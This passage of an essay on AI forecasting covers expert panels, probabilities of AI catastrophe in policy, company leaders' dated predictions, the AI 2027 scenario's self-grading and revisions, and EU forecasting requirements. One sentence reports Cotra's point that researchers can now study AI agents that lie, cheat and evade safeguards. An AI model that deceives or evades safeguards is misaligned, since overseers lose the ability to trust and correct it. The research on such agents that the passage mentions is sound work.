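The two panels are also not independent of each other, even if each is balanced. Bengio chairs the AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, two more members of the UN panel were senior advisers to the report, and the UN panel cites the report repeatedly. When both make the same claim, readers should often treat it as one piece of evidence rather than two.

Reporting results by group shows whether people with a stake in the subject answer differently. The LEAP panel publishes company employees' results separately, and they barely differed from those of other professions. That is reassuring for those questions, though the comparison would miss a bias that all the groups share. It also requires individual answers, which a jointly written report does not provide. The report's organisers would have to survey contributors on the main findings before publication, which would take little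 effort and would also record dissent.

### Do probabilities of catastrophe belong in policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, both worked on the AI Safety Report, Narayanan as a senior adviser and Kapoor as a writer. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), they argue from the principle that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept. A probability can provide that justification only if it has a sound basis, and they consider three possible bases.

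One way to estimate a risk is from past frequency. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no past cases resemble human extinction from AI. Another way is from a theory. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use physics to work out how large an asteroid would have to be to do so. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI companies and governments will behave.

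That leaves personal judgment, and those estimates vary widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

A good track record doesn't help much either, they argue, because ordinary scores barely penalize overestimates of rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who does the same but never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would have the better Brier score.

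This figure exaggerates the problem because it assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in which questions each one gets far outweighs the tiny difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and a similar calculation gives about 80,000 forecasts. If every question is about an event with a true probability below 1%, about 800 are enough. But even 800 resolved questions about rare disasters would be hard to find, and skill at predicting dam failures might not carry over to AI.

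Narayanan and Kapoor do support forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development.

Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, is much more worried about AI but partly sympathises. Cotra compares science to a court, which excludes rumours, even true ones, because its rules prevent worse mistakes. If governments acted more readily on speculative arguments, Cotra expects that vaccine bans would be a more likely result than thoughtful AI regulation.

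The drawback of such cautious scientific norms is that consensus comes slowly. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, some eighty years before scientists reached anything like a consensus. Cotra thinks that equally cautious norms have "a serious chance of getting us killed" in the case of AI, and gives METR's programmer trials as an example of research that AI progress overtook. Cotra still hopes that scientists can agree on enough to justify serious technical standards in time, partly because they can now study AI agents that lie, cheat and evade safeguards. In the comments, Will Kiely asks how large the "serious chance" is, since the essay doesn't give a number.

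*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at Metaculus, defends probabilities more directly. It argues that they make it possible to track who predicts AI progress accurately, and that policymakers can use them alongside scenarios. The author discloses the job, which matters because Metaculus runs a forecasting platform. The argument about tracking accuracy is sound for forecasts of milestones but weak for forecasts of extinction, because nobody will be able to score them.

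A stronger reply is that leaving out the number doesn't remove it from the decision. Suppose a safety rule would cost *C* and remove a share *r* of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost *L*. On a plain comparison of costs and benefits, the rule is worthwhile if the probability of catastrophe without it is above

*C*/(*r* × *L*).

If the rule costs $50 billion and halves the risk of a $50 trillion catastrophe, the threshold probability is 50 billion/(0.5 × 50 trillion) = 0.2%. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the probability of catastrophe is below 0.2%.

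This also shows when expert disagreement matters. If one group says 2% and another says 12%, both are well above the 0.2% threshold, and the government can decide without knowing who is right. If the rule costs $1.25 trillion, the threshold is 5% and the decision depends on which group the government believes. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is most persuasive in the second case, where an expensive policy depends on a number that nobody can justify.

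The hidden number is only an upper or lower limit, and *r* and *L* are guesses too. A government may also have reasons that don't fit the formula, such as the duty to justify restrictions. But Narayanan and Kapoor's own recommendation involves a judgment about likelihood, since they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. In the discussion on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asks how they can know this if such risks are too uncertain to estimate. Englander adds that policies should also do more good than harm if the risk turns out to be high.

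Their case is therefore a good reason not to base a costly law on a survey average, but a weaker reason to withhold the full range of estimates. Without those estimates, officials will rely on their own guesses, which nobody else can examine.

Another reader of the essay points out that a single probability of catastrophe is the wrong number for policy, since it already includes a guess about what governments will do. Officials need to know how much a particular measure would change the risk. The biosecurity panel described earlier addressed this by estimating the risk of an epidemic with and without safeguards. Both figures are judgments, but a critic can challenge the difference between them by asking what the safeguards would prevent.

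## AI 2027 and company leaders' predictions: dating, grading and revising forecasts

Heads of AI companies also make public predictions, usually outside any panel or survey. Many give a date, but few give a probability. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published a more demanding forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It tells the story of a fictional company called OpenBrain and gives many dated figures for test scores, revenue and computing power. In the story, AI takes over programming at the company and then far surpasses humans, all during 2027.

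### What leaders' statements leave out

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was "plausible" that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it met the first goal on time. OpenAI described the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

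That description includes no list of tasks or success rate, and OpenAI judged its own result. The company published data with the announcement. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), OpenAI's research staff now log 3.1 workdays of AI effort for every eight hours of human work, though the AI rarely does high-level planning. These figures measure how much researchers use AI, but not how often it succeeds at a task that takes a few days.

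Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In late 2025, *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to make this prediction testable. It inferred that such an AI could do nearly all AI research without human help, nearly all the remote scientific work at a typical company or laboratory, and most remote white-collar jobs. If AI clearly can't do these things by the start of July 2027, the prediction will have failed.

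Anthropic's wording ranged from "we expect" to "could", so Redwood assumed the company meant about 50%. Redwood's own estimate was 6%. The 50% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not powerful AI arrives in time. Redwood's gets 0.004 if it doesn't and 0.88 if it does.

Redwood also worked backwards from Anthropic's prediction. If the prediction was right, AI should make research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and five times as fast by September, and automate their work by December. Anthropic hadn't published such milestones, which would have given outsiders something to check more than a year before the deadline.

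The third statement is from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who expected AI to be writing 90% of code between June and September 2025. Redwood thinks this didn't come true but calls the situation complicated, partly because the share of code AI writes is a poor measure of how useful it is. Anthropic's employees reported that AI made them only 20% to 40% faster at a time when it was probably writing most of the code they kept.

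| Statement | Date | What somebody has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Altman: intern-level research assistant | September 2026 | A probability, a set of tasks, a pass mark and an outside judge |
| Anthropic: powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | A probability, a last day and a test for each ability |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | June–September 2025 | A probability, whose code counts and how to count it |

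Whoever adds these details afterwards has a lot of influence over the verdict. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous public log, marks a 2016 statement by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton as wrong. Hinton said that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training them. The log tests whether AI displaced radiologists, whose numbers grew. But AI could in principle read scans better than radiologists without displacing them, so the log graded a different claim from the one Hinton made.

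### How the AI 2027 team graded itself

*AI 2027* needed much less reconstruction because many of its figures came with dates. Four of these figures are below. SWE-bench Verified is a test of fixing real software bugs, and annualised revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

| Quantity | *AI 2027* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
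| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Its annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Its annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, turned such comparisons into a "pace of progress" multiplier. A value of 1 means that the world is moving as fast as the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario had it reaching $500 billion in about two months, but it took about six, so a simple calculation gives a pace of 2/6, or 0.33. On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario predicted a gain of 13 points from 72%, and the actual gain was 2.5 points, about a fifth as much.

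In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress was running at roughly 65% of the pace predicted in AI 2027. Counting from April 2025, the start of 2027 was 21 months away and the end was 33. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, which moves the events of 2027 to between December 2027 and July 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

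The 65% is an average over categories of prediction, which stops a subject with many similar predictions from dominating. Averaging over the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo published these two figures as well, though they thought them worse indicators.

In July they added a note that newer data pointed to about 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, gives a range of 70% to 90%. Some of the increase may come from the team dropping its old predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, which include the SWE-bench miss, and for computing power in late 2025. The effect of dropping the computing power predictions is less clear, since that growth had been mostly on pace. The team disclosed both changes, but a fixed list of predictions would make the grades easier to compare.

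Errors in the original forecast also complicate the grading. The time horizon at 80% success was growing at 1.04 times the pace of the curve that the team's model should have produced, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the team's published graph, which contained a mistake. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, a team member explains that the grade for how much AI speeds up AI research looked very low mostly because the team had changed its estimate of the starting speedup. For example, if the scenario had the speedup rising from 1.2 to 1.5, and the team now thinks it rose from 1.0 to 1.25, then it grew by 0.25 instead of 0.3, which is nearly on pace. But it is only 0.05 above the scenario's starting point, which is 17% of the predicted rise.

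The scenario's descriptions are harder to grade than its numbers. In February the team judged most of the descriptions to be on pace. By August it judged the mid-2026 part more of a miss, because the Chinese government had apparently not merged the country's AI projects as the scenario predicted. The team has an interest in giving itself good grades, but it published a spreadsheet of its numerical predictions and results, so others can check those grades.

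### The most likely year and the median

Many people took the title of *AI 2027* as a forecast that AGI would arrive in 2027. It was the team's most likely single year, but their medians were later. The two differ whenever the probabilities have a long tail of later dates, as in this invented example:

| Year AGI arrives | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
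| 2028 | 15% | 43% |
| 2029 | 12% | 55% |
| Later or never | 45% | 100% |

If no later year gets more than 12%, 2027 is the most likely year for AGI to arrive, although this forecaster thinks there is a 72% chance that it won't have arrived by the end of that year. The median is 2029, when the cumulative probability passes 50%.

When AI 2027 came out, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the AI Futures Project complains that the Guardian and other newspapers compared its old most likely year with later figures of a different kind, exaggerating how far its views had moved. It admits that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently. It added a note about them to the scenario's front page only in November 2025, seven months after publication.

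A story also has to include details that its authors consider unlikely. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that the team chose what seemed most likely on the main points and then had to fill in specifics, such as the AI's exact goals. If ten independent details each have an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. It therefore makes sense to grade the scenario piece by piece, as the team did, rather than call it false because one piece failed.

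The scenario's single storyline also leaves out a disagreement among its forecasters. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2025) helped write the timeline forecast behind *AI 2027*, but its estimate of how long AI would take to surpass the best human programmers was about three times as long as the other forecasters' estimates.

### The main criticism of the model

The team supported its dates with a mathematical model. In June 2025, titotal, the critic of LEAP's first report, examined the model at length and argued that it had neither a strong theoretical justification nor a good fit to past data. titotal also argued that people shouldn't base life decisions on it. Many different curves fit the few existing measurements of time horizons and give very different dates.

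A central dispute was about how time horizons grow. In ordinary exponential growth, each doubling takes equally long. The team gave a 45% weight to faster growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60 months in total. The horizon therefore becomes infinite within five years, whether it starts at a minute or a day.

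*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defends the assumption of faster-than-exponential growth. A task's length is the time a human needs for it, so an AI that beats humans at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon by definition, and exponential growth would never reach that. This is a good argument that growth must speed up at some point before AI surpasses people at everything. It doesn't show that the speed-up has started, and the forecast date depends heavily on when it does.

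The team accepted several other criticisms and paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. Fixing one bug that titotal found in the model, which had helped to justify the scenario's dates, delayed the median date for a superhuman programmer by about nine months. All the corrections together moved the median in one version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029, and cut the chance of such a programmer by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

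titotal declined to offer an alternative forecast, which would probably also be shaky, and recommended plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The team replied that some decisions depend on a date anyway. Lifland's example is whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a career. Someone who ignores AGI when deciding is in effect assuming that it is far away. This is a fair reply, but it supports having some estimate and not this particular model. Lifland himself didn't fully trust the model, and in April 2025 gave 2030 as the median for a superhuman programmer when the model's output was December 2028.

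### Later, then earlier

The AI Futures Project keeps a dated record of the two forecasters' medians for AGI. Between April 2025 and January 2026 both moved later:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Part of the reason was a new model. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), it predicted full automation of programming three to five years later than the old model, largely because it projected that AI would speed up AI research less before that point.

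In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of programming moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). The reasons given include a shorter doubling time and new models with longer time horizons. In August the team's dates moved slightly earlier again, and the team began to rely more on how much AI speeds up programmers, because nobody knows what time horizon would amount to full automation.

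The largest revision followed METR's investigation of Anthropic in November. METR had found that progress was running at about 1.9 times its earlier rate and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so the AI-driven speedup is about 1.7 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%.

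All the forecasters on the team now think that an AI that could replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. The new model predicted a weaker speedup than the old one, and METR's estimate suggests that this change was a mistake. This doesn't show that the old model was sound, because its bugs were real and a faulty model can still give a roughly correct date.

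The November revision relies heavily on METR's judgment. METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall ratio of 1.3, and at that ratio the same calculation gives an AI-driven speedup of only 1.24. Zvi points out that six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, so the team could perhaps have made part of its revision then.

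### What a probability adds

People can score a probability, as the Anthropic example shows, and use it to decide whether something is worth doing. Lifland would still go to law school if there were a 10% chance of AGI arriving during the course, but might not at 60%, and the word "plausible" could describe either chance.

Precise numbers also carry information, at least for some subjects. In 2018 the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues reported a test on more than 800,000 geopolitical forecasts. When they rounded the forecasters' percentages to the few levels that phrases like "likely" can express, the forecasts became less accurate. Those questions mostly resolved within months, so the result is good evidence for giving exact numbers on next year's AI milestones but weaker evidence for giving them on milestones in 2050.

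### What a date adds

A prediction without a date can't fail, because its author can always say that the event is still to come. With a date, even the passage of time without the event is evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in each of the next three years, or 60% in total, and a 40% chance of arriving later or never. The first year passes without it. The remaining possibilities add up to 80%, so the chance for each of the other two years is now

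0.20/0.80 = 25%,

and their total is 50%. The forecaster should therefore be less confident that AGI will arrive within the original three years (50% instead of 60%), but more confident about each year that remains (25% instead of 20%).

The median can move later for the same reason. In the table of invented probabilities above, 72% of the probability remains if 2026 and 2027 pass without AGI. Suppose the forecaster originally put 10% on 2030. The years 2028 to 2030 then hold 37/72, or 51%, of what remains, so the median moves from 2029 to 2030 only because two years have passed without AGI.

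### What revision adds

Revising a forecast brings in new evidence while it can still affect decisions. In 2020, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues found that the most accurate forecasters in a four-year geopolitical tournament made frequent, small updates, while less skilled ones tended to keep their first answer or make rare, large changes. This is a correlation, so making frequent, small updates won't necessarily make a forecaster more accurate, and major news still warrants a large update.

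The AI Futures Project's record suggests that its forecasters used to update too slowly. Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland's median went from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and 2031. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, the chance of all five moving earlier would have been about 3%. Lifland wrote in 2022 of having "badly underestimated progress" on two benchmarks. Since April 2025 the revisions have gone in both directions, which is more like what we would expect from someone who uses the evidence well.

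### Objections

One objection is that numbers make guesses look scientific. Narayanan and Kapoor, whose policy argument was discussed in the previous section, reposted their essay in October 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In a new introduction, they write that these probabilities hide vague intuitions behind "a facade of quantification". They limit the complaint to existential risk and consider numerical forecasts good in general, and Narayanan advises the LEAP panel. AGI dates fall somewhere between existential risk and more ordinary forecasting questions. A forecaster can reduce the false precision in these dates by giving a range and by stating which part comes from a model and which from judgment. The AI Futures Project does both, and its latest range, 35% to 65%, is wide.

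Another objection is that the important questions are too distant to score. Interim milestones like Redwood's and scenarios with figures for each year help, but they test only the intermediate steps a forecaster expects. Events can match a forecast until 2026 and still diverge from it in 2027. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found no relationship between accuracy on near-term questions and views about the long term. Milestones are therefore most useful for judging the part of a forecast that comes soon after them.

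A more cynical objection is that forecasters revise to avoid blame, so that AGI always remains three years away. Repeating that forecast every year isn't necessarily inconsistent. Someone who always gives a 60% chance within three years is implying a 26% chance for each year. But at that rate, the chance of ten years passing without AGI is only about 5%, so a decade without it would be evidence against the forecasts. Readers can check this only if the old forecasts are still available.

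A public log of versions keeps earlier forecasts on the record. Each entry needs the date, the probability, the exact definition and the reason for any change. AI Forecast Ledger's page on Hinton's prediction does some of this, with dated notes showing when the Ledger withdrew a verdict for regrading and when it restored one. The AI Futures Project's record goes back to 2018 and includes the embarrassing entries, such as Kokotajlo's rough median of 2070 from that year.

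The log should also record changes to a forecast's definitions and conditions. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts now assume AI development proceeds as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, its documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, while some of the team assumed there would be none. The new condition is clearer, but it could make the forecasts for 2027 impossible to score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Amodei has called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division support it. If the companies do slow down and AGI doesn't arrive in 2027, nobody will know whether the forecast was wrong. The team could avoid this by also publishing the probability of a slowdown and a forecast for the case where one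 happens.

### How well did the leaders do?

In October 2026 Todd compared several groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. For the most part, only company leaders overestimated it, and their overestimates were slight. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months.

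This error is small in months but can be large relative to the length of the prediction. A prediction that takes 18 months instead of six has come true at a third of the expected pace, well below the 70% to 90% for *AI 2027*, which Todd ranks among the most accurate forecasts. The difference matters for longer predictions. In March 2025, Anthropic's predicted date for powerful AI, "early 2027", was about two years away. If leaders are typically up to a year late, powerful AI should arrive by early 2028, but if their predictions take up to three times as long as they say, it could arrive as late as 2031.

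AI Forecast Ledger's results look much worse for the leaders. By September 2026 it had settled five predictions and judged four of them wrong, including one each by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doesn't run an AI company, made the only correct one, that AI would reach gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. But grading predictions only as right or wrong doesn't distinguish one that comes true three months late from one that never comes true. The log also covers the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than average. And without probabilities, one success in five could be a very poor record or, for someone who gave each prediction a 20% chance, a perfectly calibrated one.

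Other groups' forecasts were sometimes accurate too. Epoch AI found that in a survey about 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median forecast was also about right on a test of AI research tasks, but it was 20 points too low on the hacking benchmark Cybench. Respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, and the best score was 81%. Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated the pace of progress therefore fits the longer forecasts and the events of 2026 better than the one-year forecasts for 2025.

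Company leaders have a stake in their forecasts, since the promise of powerful AI attracts investors, customers and staff. In Todd's comparison, they still did better than people with less to gain, so a stake does not prove a forecast wrong. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people to predict the recent progress in mathematics. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". The academic researchers in the AI Impacts survey, most of whom had much less at stake, were off by 28 years.

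Leaders also see models before the public does, which may explain some of their success. Luck may explain some of it too, because anyone who habitually predicts "soon" will look accurate when progress is unusually fast, whether or not they have good reasons, and eighteen months is only a single test. Leaders' stake in their forecasts is a reason to ask for a probability, a definition and an outside judge. In the case of Altman's research intern forecast, OpenAI had an interest in announcing success and was the only judge of it, which would be a problem even if its judgment was correct.

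### What the EU asks developers to forecast

Developers can follow the European Union's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) to comply with part of the EU's AI law. Its safety chapter applies to providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies that sign it sort serious risks into tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution. A template from METR (2025), based mainly on this chapter, has a section headed "Estimated timelines to higher tiers".

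A company can meet this request with a range such as "2027 to 2029" and no probability, which is hard to score. A probability distribution would be much better, particularly if the company kept every version and published them all once the date had passed. Outsiders could then check whether the dates the company gave its regulator matched the ones its chief executive gave investors.
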